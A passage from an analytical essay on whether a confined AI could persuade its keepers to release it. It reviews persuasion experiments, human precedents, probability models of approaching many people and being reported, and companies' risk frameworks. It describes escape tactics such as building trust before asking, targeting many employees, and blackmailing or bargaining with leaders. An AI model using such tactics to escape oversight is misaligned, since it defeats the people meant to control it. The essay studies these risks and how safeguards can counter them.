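and gaining *g* points takes 10^(*g*/*s*) times as much. The table applies this to the three slopes of Hackenburg and colleagues, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Models used for the slope | Points per tenfold increase | Gain from 100 times the computing power | Increase needed for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.3) | 2 million times (50,000 to 2 billion) |
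| Open models with identical later training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) | 3.7 (2.8 to 4.5) | 290,000 times (28,000 to 11 million) |
| Models trained further by their developers | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) | 0.6 (−2.4 to 3.7) | about 10³¹ times (250,000 to never) |

For a hundredfold increase in computing power, the estimates in the first two rows are fairly close, and neither suggests a sudden leap in influence. Estimates of the computing power needed for a ten-point gain range from tens of thousands of times today's level to an amount nobody could ever build. They vary this much because the slope is in the exponent of that calculation, so a small error that hardly matters over two tenfold steps changes the result enormously.

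The intervals also understate the uncertainty because they assume that the straight line continues. The models in the trial spanned slightly less than five tenfold increases in scale, and at the average slope, a gain of ten points would take more than six further increases. The scale of the largest models was also an outside estimate. In the single-message trial, larger models did better mostly because they stopped making basic mistakes, and further scaling can't repeat that gain. In conversation, the gains correlated with the number of claims, and a person can read only a limited number of claims.

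But persuasion could also improve faster than the line suggests. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, as the two versions of GPT-4o show, and a new training method could add several points without any increase in scale. An ability that appears only above the human level also would not show up in this range of models. The slope is therefore reasonable evidence that the next step or two in scale alone won't produce a large jump. It provides little evidence about a mind moderately better than the best humans, because nobody knows how much computing power such a mind would need.

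The frontier models of 2026 seem to follow the same pattern. In the canvasser experiment, they moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for the best model in the 2025 trial. The comparison is loose because the issues were different and the newer models all had instructions to use facts. The expert comparison finished collecting data in May 2026, so it does not include GPT-6 Astra or other models released since.

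### How long the effects last

A change of opinion that fades within a week might still matter if the machine's keeper only has to press a button once, but it matters less if he has to persuade a committee or keep the machine's secret. In the 2025 trial, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that David Rand, who helped run that trial and another on elections, told the news agency AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. He added that researchers seldom find any effect a month later.

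In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a longer follow-up with participants in the expert comparison, about five to ten months after most of the conversations. The effects had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been a person or an AI. When people in the charity experiment received another £1, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The AI's initial advantage had evidently not given it any special lasting influence.

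Changes to other beliefs seem to last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories, and their belief in the theories was still lower two months later. This may be because someone who has learned why a piece of evidence is false seldom hears a counterargument, while arguments about immigration or taxes are always in the news. A more recent paper by Costello and colleagues (2026) reports in its title that language models also "can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies".

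In two smaller experiments, the effects of talking to an AI did not fade over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people answered questions about how readily they accept that they might be wrong. Scores rose after a reflective conversation with an AI, and the increase was the same size two weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, and the shift was, if anything, larger after two weeks. But that experiment had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance after the researchers removed two outliers.

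Nearly all of these trials measured a single conversation, or a few on different subjects, while a machine's keeper might talk to it every day. Suppose that each conversation adds *e* points and that a share *q* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect just after each one settles at

*e*/(1 − *q*).

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, the effect of monthly conversations would peak at about 17 points. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 81 per cent remains after a week, and weekly conversations would peak at about 52 points. The second figure is surely too high, because it assumes that the persuader never runs out of good arguments and the listener never tires of them. Even so, repetition could matter much more than a few points' difference in skill. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data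 for studying repetition, collected from people who discussed the same topic with one of four models over four weeks.

### From opinions to acts

A person guarding a confined AI may become more sympathetic to it without letting it out. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes of opinion lead to action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people across two experiments. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, gave a name and email address and agreed to receive further messages.

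Talking with the AI for about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI had less effect when the request was more tedious. Participants in the first experiment could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, and the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average. That increase was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

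An approach's effect on opinions was only weakly related to its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

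These correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.55. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The poor result for facts is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random. That result also means that the link between claims and opinions in the expert comparison may not apply to acts. The AI that beat the canvassers at raising money did use facts, but they were about what a donation would achieve.

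Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. In politics, the first effect is called persuasion and the second mobilisation. A machine trying to escape would have a much easier task with a keeper who already thinks it should be free but has not acted. Keepers chosen for their opposition would be more like the non-supporters, who became more sympathetic but were less likely to act.

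### What the trials leave out

The participants were paid, and although they could leave early, most stayed and read what the AI wrote. Outside a trial, few people will spend 14 minutes reading facts about the pension age from a chatbot they did not ask for. Tadepalli argues that the studies' results have not carried over to politics, where every campaign has access to such models and the effects should be visible by now. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab, but warns that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its skill at mathematics or hacking.

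Getting its keeper's attention is less of an obstacle for a machine, because his job may require him to read what it writes. This makes the trials a better guide to his situation than to an election campaign. They are a worse guide in other respects, because participants could give away a few pounds at most, and nobody had a job, a reputation or other people's safety at stake. A keeper who thinks that opening the box could be a disaster has far more reason to defend his opinion than a participant who doesn't much care about the pension age.

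A shift in points is also hard to translate into changed decisions. In the election studies that Rand described to AFP, opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and about one in ten respondents in those countries changed their voting intention. In the United States, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and about one respondent in 25 changed their intention. Rand pointed out that intentions are not votes. The number of people who change their decision also depends on how many start near the middle of the scale. Moving a firm opponent from 5 to 30 would be a huge effect by the standards of these trials, but he would still say no.

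In most of the trials, each listener also heard only one side. A real audience can ask someone else, and the other side may have an AI too. If two equally good persuaders argued against each other, much of their influence might cancel out, but these experiments did not test that. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg et al. note that the AI's advantage may not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts. A keeper already trusts their colleagues, so an AI may not have the same advantage over them.

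Much of the influence in these trials may also have been legitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, points out that people can inspect and reject a persuader's reasons. Someone who gives to Save the Children after learning what the money does has not obviously been wronged. Other cases are less innocent because many of the claims were false, but most were true, and inventing evidence did not measurably increase persuasion.

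The argument for a low threshold is mainly about manipulation. Experimenters who have to obtain consent and explain the deception afterwards can test only mild forms of manipulation. They cannot have a machine invent an emergency at a volunteer's workplace, or spend a year becoming the volunteer's closest friend before asking for anything.

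## Deciding which level of influence counts as the threshold

Existing AI systems can out-persuade professional canvassers in a text chat, but nobody would call that taking over a mind. Whether a moderately superhuman intelligence would be enough depends on how much influence counts as the threshold. If it must be able to make any person do anything at all, perhaps no intelligence could meet the threshold.

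### Five levels of persuader

The LessWrong contributor who doubted that an AI could talk anyone into killing their grandmother also proposed five levels of persuasive ability. The lowest-level persuader is worse than a friend or a decent salesman. It might explain a well-supported theory convincingly, but it couldn't talk you into a romantic weekend away. The second level is ordinary human ability, like that of a relative who really wants something or the best salesman at the local car dealership. The third is that of a charismatic leader, such as Hitler, Rasputin or Steve Jobs, who can get people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen. A "hypnotic" persuader, at the fourth level, has a much stronger effect than any human but still can't make people do some things. At the highest level, a machine could, for example, make your arm move an inch to the left by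 playing a noise like a dial-up modem.

The hypnotic level has two versions. In the first, a persuader has a great leader's skill and applies it to many people at once, with a different approach for each. In the second, a persuader gets people to do things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible. The contributor would be surprised if anything beyond the first version were possible.

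These levels are hard to apply because they combine skill with position. A mother can get her son to send flowers on Mother's Day because he knows she will be sad if he forgets, and a car salesman can offer a test drive. A chatbot has no such relationship and no car to offer, and anyone it annoys can end the conversation. So an AI that out-argues debaters on pension policy may still be below the ordinary human level at getting someone to buy flowers. A sealed machine has no money, body or mutual friends, so the most relevant human feats are those people achieved mainly with words.

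### What human persuaders have achieved

Charismatic leaders are weak evidence that words alone can redirect a whole life, because much of their influence came from circumstances. Steve Jobs was famous for his "reality distortion field", but it had little effect on anything except sales of computers and phones. Rasputin's hold on the Russian royal couple rested largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and noblemen who resented his influence murdered him. Hitler had posters, newspapers and radio, and many of his listeners already agreed with him. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) found that Nazi broadcasts worked best in places with a history of antisemitism and backfired where there had been little. Most agitators never found a willing public and have been forgotten. A machine with Hitler's skill as a speaker would not necessarily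 have his success.

High-control groups, or cults, ask even more of their followers, and usually fail to get it. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker reports that about nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain did not join, and that most of those who did join left within two years. These people had been curious enough to attend, and the recruiters had days to persuade them. But in 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana, most of them after their leader, Jim Jones, ordered them to drink poison. Jones had led some of them for many years and had moved them to a remote jungle. Persuasion explains only some of the deaths, because Jones had armed guards and about a third of the dead were children, and even that persuasion took years of isolation and dependence.

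Hypnosis, the obvious precedent for a machine that overrides the will, has a poor record of doing so. Orne and Evans (1965) told six hypnotised volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, reach into a dish of acid and throw acid at an assistant. Hidden safeguards prevented any injury. Five of the six tried to do all three, as did all six members of another group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Hypnosis apparently added nothing to the authority of the laboratory. Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the researchers to keep everyone safe.

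That authority alone is powerful. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 volunteers followed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end. A machine behind a text terminal would be more like the experimenter on the telephone, and its keeper would not think of it as being in charge.

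Long-running fraud comes closest to a boxed machine's situation, since the swindlers often work through text messages and their victims have something to guard. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small bank in Kansas, sent about $47 million of its money to criminals who had drawn him into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The bank failed, and a court sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison. Strangers got him to do this despite his professional training, legal duties and colleagues. But he expected to get the money back with a profit, and they never convinced him that ruining his bank was a good idea. Such criminals also write to enormous numbers of people who never send anything.

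Prisons show how well confinement works when the prisoner can talk to the guards. A LessWrong contributor notes that prisoners generally cannot talk their way out, which suggests that a well-designed system can hold a mind of human ability. Such systems occasionally fail. In 2015 Joyce Mitchell, who supervised a tailor shop in a New York prison, smuggled tools to two murderers who had spent months winning her over, and they cut their way out.

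People of ordinary intelligence have persuaded others to betray a serious trust when they had months, a susceptible target and usually a false story. A human could therefore sometimes persuade someone to let an AI out of its box. Outside the AI-box role-plays, there is no good precedent for doing this to a particular, determined stranger in two hours. The claim about a transhuman mind is most plausible if "enough" means enough to repeat the human successes more often, and least plausible if it means enough to succeed with anyone.

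### Adults, children and superhuman persuasion

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that superhuman persuasion is hard to imagine, and suggests thinking of an intelligent adult who convinces a child to act against the child's own interests. The adult may know more, reason better, be more skilled at psychological manipulation or be willing to ignore ethical limits. Being willing to ignore ethical limits doesn't require intelligence, and swindlers already do it.

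Comparing superhuman persuasion to an adult persuading a small child makes it easier to picture, but doesn't help much in locating the threshold. Adults control a child's food, money and contact with other people, yet they often fail to persuade three-year-olds to put on their shoes. The gap in ability between an adult and a small child is also so large that the comparison suits a superintelligence better than a mind moderately above the best humans. A bright fifteen-year-old warned about a particular adult would be a closer match for the keeper, and probably much harder to fool.

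Bengio and colleagues also argue that people's defences work against manipulation by other humans, and that a superintelligence might, like Go programs, find strategies very different from the ones we are prepared for. But a persuader cannot practise against itself as those programs could.

In their argument about leaders, the machine needs less skill because it has to win over only the person at the top of a strict hierarchy. Everyone else will follow orders. The machine might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in exchange for help, or use hacking to obtain money and blackmail material. This is bargaining or coercion more than persuasion, but it could produce the same result. A machine with other superhuman abilities could have much to offer, so it might need very little insight into the dictator's mind.

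In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. If he is right, a persuader could become dangerous without reaching transhuman intelligence. The comparison with canvassers and debaters gives his prediction limited support, since the winning models persuaded better than experts in text without being better than people at everything. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) says events have proved him right, citing people's relationships with chatbots. But people who seek out a chatbot's company and grow fond of it haven't resisted it, so their attachments are weak evidence about whether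 an AI could persuade a keeper who resists.

Others have predicted far more than winning debates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems might one day know exactly which words would make people do what the systems want, in which case merely letting one send emails would give it vast power. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who calls the brain "a great place to exploit" because we do not understand exactly how it works. Our ignorance is a good reason not to call such an exploit impossible, but it is not evidence that one exists or that a mind slightly better than ours would find it.

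By October 2025, Altman was more worried about persuasion that nobody intends. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from its users and subtly convinces them of something. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Both could be right, because tiny changes in opinion can add up across hundreds of millions of users.

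### Words, channels and vigilance

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. His objection to the highest level of persuasion is convincing. In the nearest thing to remote control of a brain, researchers triggered or suppressed seizures in rats by activating particular neurons. They had to insert proteins that made the neurons sensitive to light and then shine a light on the exposed brain. Causing a seizure is also much cruder than getting someone to walk across a room and unlock a door.

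Most people who worry about persuasion, though, are worried about exchanges longer than ten words. The criminals who emptied the Kansas bank, for example, could send as many words as they liked.

If ten words could plausibly follow each word, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 500 words, but finding the right one is hard because the persuader learns little about the listener from typed replies. Similarly, two computers can display exactly the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack that works on one will usually fail on the other, and an attacker who sees only the screens cannot tell which is which. A persuader with the same difficulty may have to rely on approaches that work on many people, such as offering a million pounds. The persuader would have to make the offer credible, but would not need a deep model of the listener.

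Defenders of the higher levels point out that artificial neural networks have such weaknesses. An "adversarial example" is an input with small, often unnoticeable changes that make a network give a wrong answer, sometimes one the attacker has chosen. But attackers usually find these inputs by studying the network's internal numbers or by testing many variations on it. An attacker can't study a keeper's brain this way, and can't test many variations on him because he remembers failed attempts and can leave.

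The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are far less gullible than their reputation suggests. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and what he wants, and demand better reasons for more surprising claims. On this account, propaganda works mainly on people who are already inclined to agree, as the study of Nazi radio found. His account also suggests that a keeper has a good defence, because he knows from the start that the machine may want to get out.

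A machine could exploit weaknesses in this vigilance. It relies partly on a speaker's record, and a machine could give accurate, helpful answers for a year before it asked for anything. Bengio and colleagues expect that a rogue AI might build trust this way, then nudge someone choosing between two actions towards the one that suits its plan. The keeper would have no surprising claim to examine. Mercier's account also implies that people yield to good reasons, which is usually a strength. But if a machine could argue better for a bad conclusion than anyone could argue against it, it might have more success with a thoughtful keeper than with a stubborn one.

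### Approaching many people

A persuader who is free to choose among many people does not need to be able to convince any particular one. If each person has an independent chance *p* of complying, then the chance that at least one of *n* people complies is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would comply. A persuader with a single target will almost certainly fail, but one who approaches 1,000 independently chosen people has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. With 3,000 people, the chance is 95 per cent.

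The skill a machine needs to get out depends on how many people could help it. To have an even chance, a machine with one keeper must be able to persuade him half of the time. If any of 20 employees could release it, a 3.4 per cent success rate with each would be enough, and if any of 1,000 could, 0.07 per cent would be enough. Altman told Cowen that about 10 per cent of the world uses ChatGPT in a given week, which is roughly 800 million people. Even if only one user in a million would do something drastic because a chatbot asked, that would be 800 people. Few of them would guard anything important, but some could rent a server, move money or carry a message.

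Failed attempts can also give the plan away, as Bengio and colleagues note. Suppose that each person who refuses has a chance *r* of reporting the approach, and that the first report puts an end to the whole effort. However many people the machine could approach, its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is

*p*/(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *r* at one in 100, the chance is only 9 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if one refuser in 1,000 would report the request. An odd request from a chatbot may seem too trivial to report, so automatic monitoring of conversations could matter more than the keepers' willpower.

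Requiring two people to agree has the opposite effect. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of complying, both will comply in only one in a million attempts, and a machine that tried 1,000 separate pairs would have a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The protection is weaker if the first person to give way helps to persuade the second, as a trusted colleague could. Whoever designs the safeguards can decide how many people are able to release a system, how many must agree and how easily they can report an attempt to persuade them. These decisions could raise or lower the skill a machine needs by a factor of hundreds.

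### Harm to vulnerable users

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, so even very rare reactions produce many cases. Cowen asked Altman about "LLM psychosis", in which someone loses touch with reality during long conversations with a language model. Altman called it "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". He said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT because, when it played a role or pretended to write a book, it could encourage delusions in a small number of users.

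OpenAI estimated later the same month that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning. Among 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures include users in distress for any reason, so they don't show how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Some people may have turned to it because they were already in crisis.

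Individual cases give more detail about what happened. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Chat records can establish what a chatbot wrote to someone, and a court can decide whether the company should have prevented it, but neither can show what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT.

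Experiments can show causation but have so far studied milder effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. The earlier trial of a manipulative AI agent is better causal evidence, but it did not test whether people would act on their choices in their own lives.

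If chatbots did cause some of the serious cases, they did it without superhuman skill and probably without any plan. They may have mostly agreed with ideas users already had, which is easier than changing someone's mind. A keeper who has begun to suspect that his machine is suffering unjustly might be vulnerable to the same kind of agreement, even if no argument could have made him suspect it in the first place.

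### Official thresholds

Companies and regulators have had to choose thresholds before anyone settled these questions. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), its rules for handling potentially catastrophic risks, set four levels of persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce it at almost no cost.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for the level |
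|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical human writer, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Someone who could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It could help to control states and extract secrets |

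OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 as Medium for persuasion. In one test, o1's arguments were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of those that people had written on a Reddit forum for changing minds. It is unclear whether today's models would count as High, because a trial of 14-minute chats cannot measure whether a model matches a country-wide change agent, who has followers, an organisation and years to work.

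The Critical level is also higher than an attacker would need. A system that could persuade one person in 100 to act against their interests would fall far short of "almost anyone". But if any of an organisation's 100 employees could release the system, it would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one it could persuade to do so.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk belongs on this list if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

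It is unclear from the announcement which criterion persuasion fails. Researchers can measure persuasion, at least in short conversations. Its effects on opinion are neither instantaneous nor irremediable, since they usually shrink within months. But if a dangerous machine persuaded its keeper to release it, the release might be both, even if the keeper soon regretted it.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that, with the removal, OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's view that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". He objects that covering persuasion was one of the original framework's best features and that other companies' equivalents lacked it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls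 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI's change. A model reaches the company's warning level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm on a large scale. The standard depends on harm as well as persuasive skill, so a model that was more persuasive than every canvasser might not meet it. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro, then its most capable model, had not reached the level.

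The company's researchers have since published a way to test for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026), about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. When instructed to manipulate people, the model did so, and it changed some of their beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a test that only counted those tactics could misjudge how dangerous a model is.

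Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with EU law. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. This risk covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, particularly through long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The code sets no common score that counts as dangerous and expects developers to define measurable levels themselves.

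OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the company's public summary under the code, defines three levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring makes sense for election propaganda, which takes many messages and leaves traces. It offers less protection against a model that, before release, persuades its own operator to let it go. The framework would class that as a loss of control, but its levels for that risk measure how well a model can work alone and avoid detection, and don't measure its ability to persuade.
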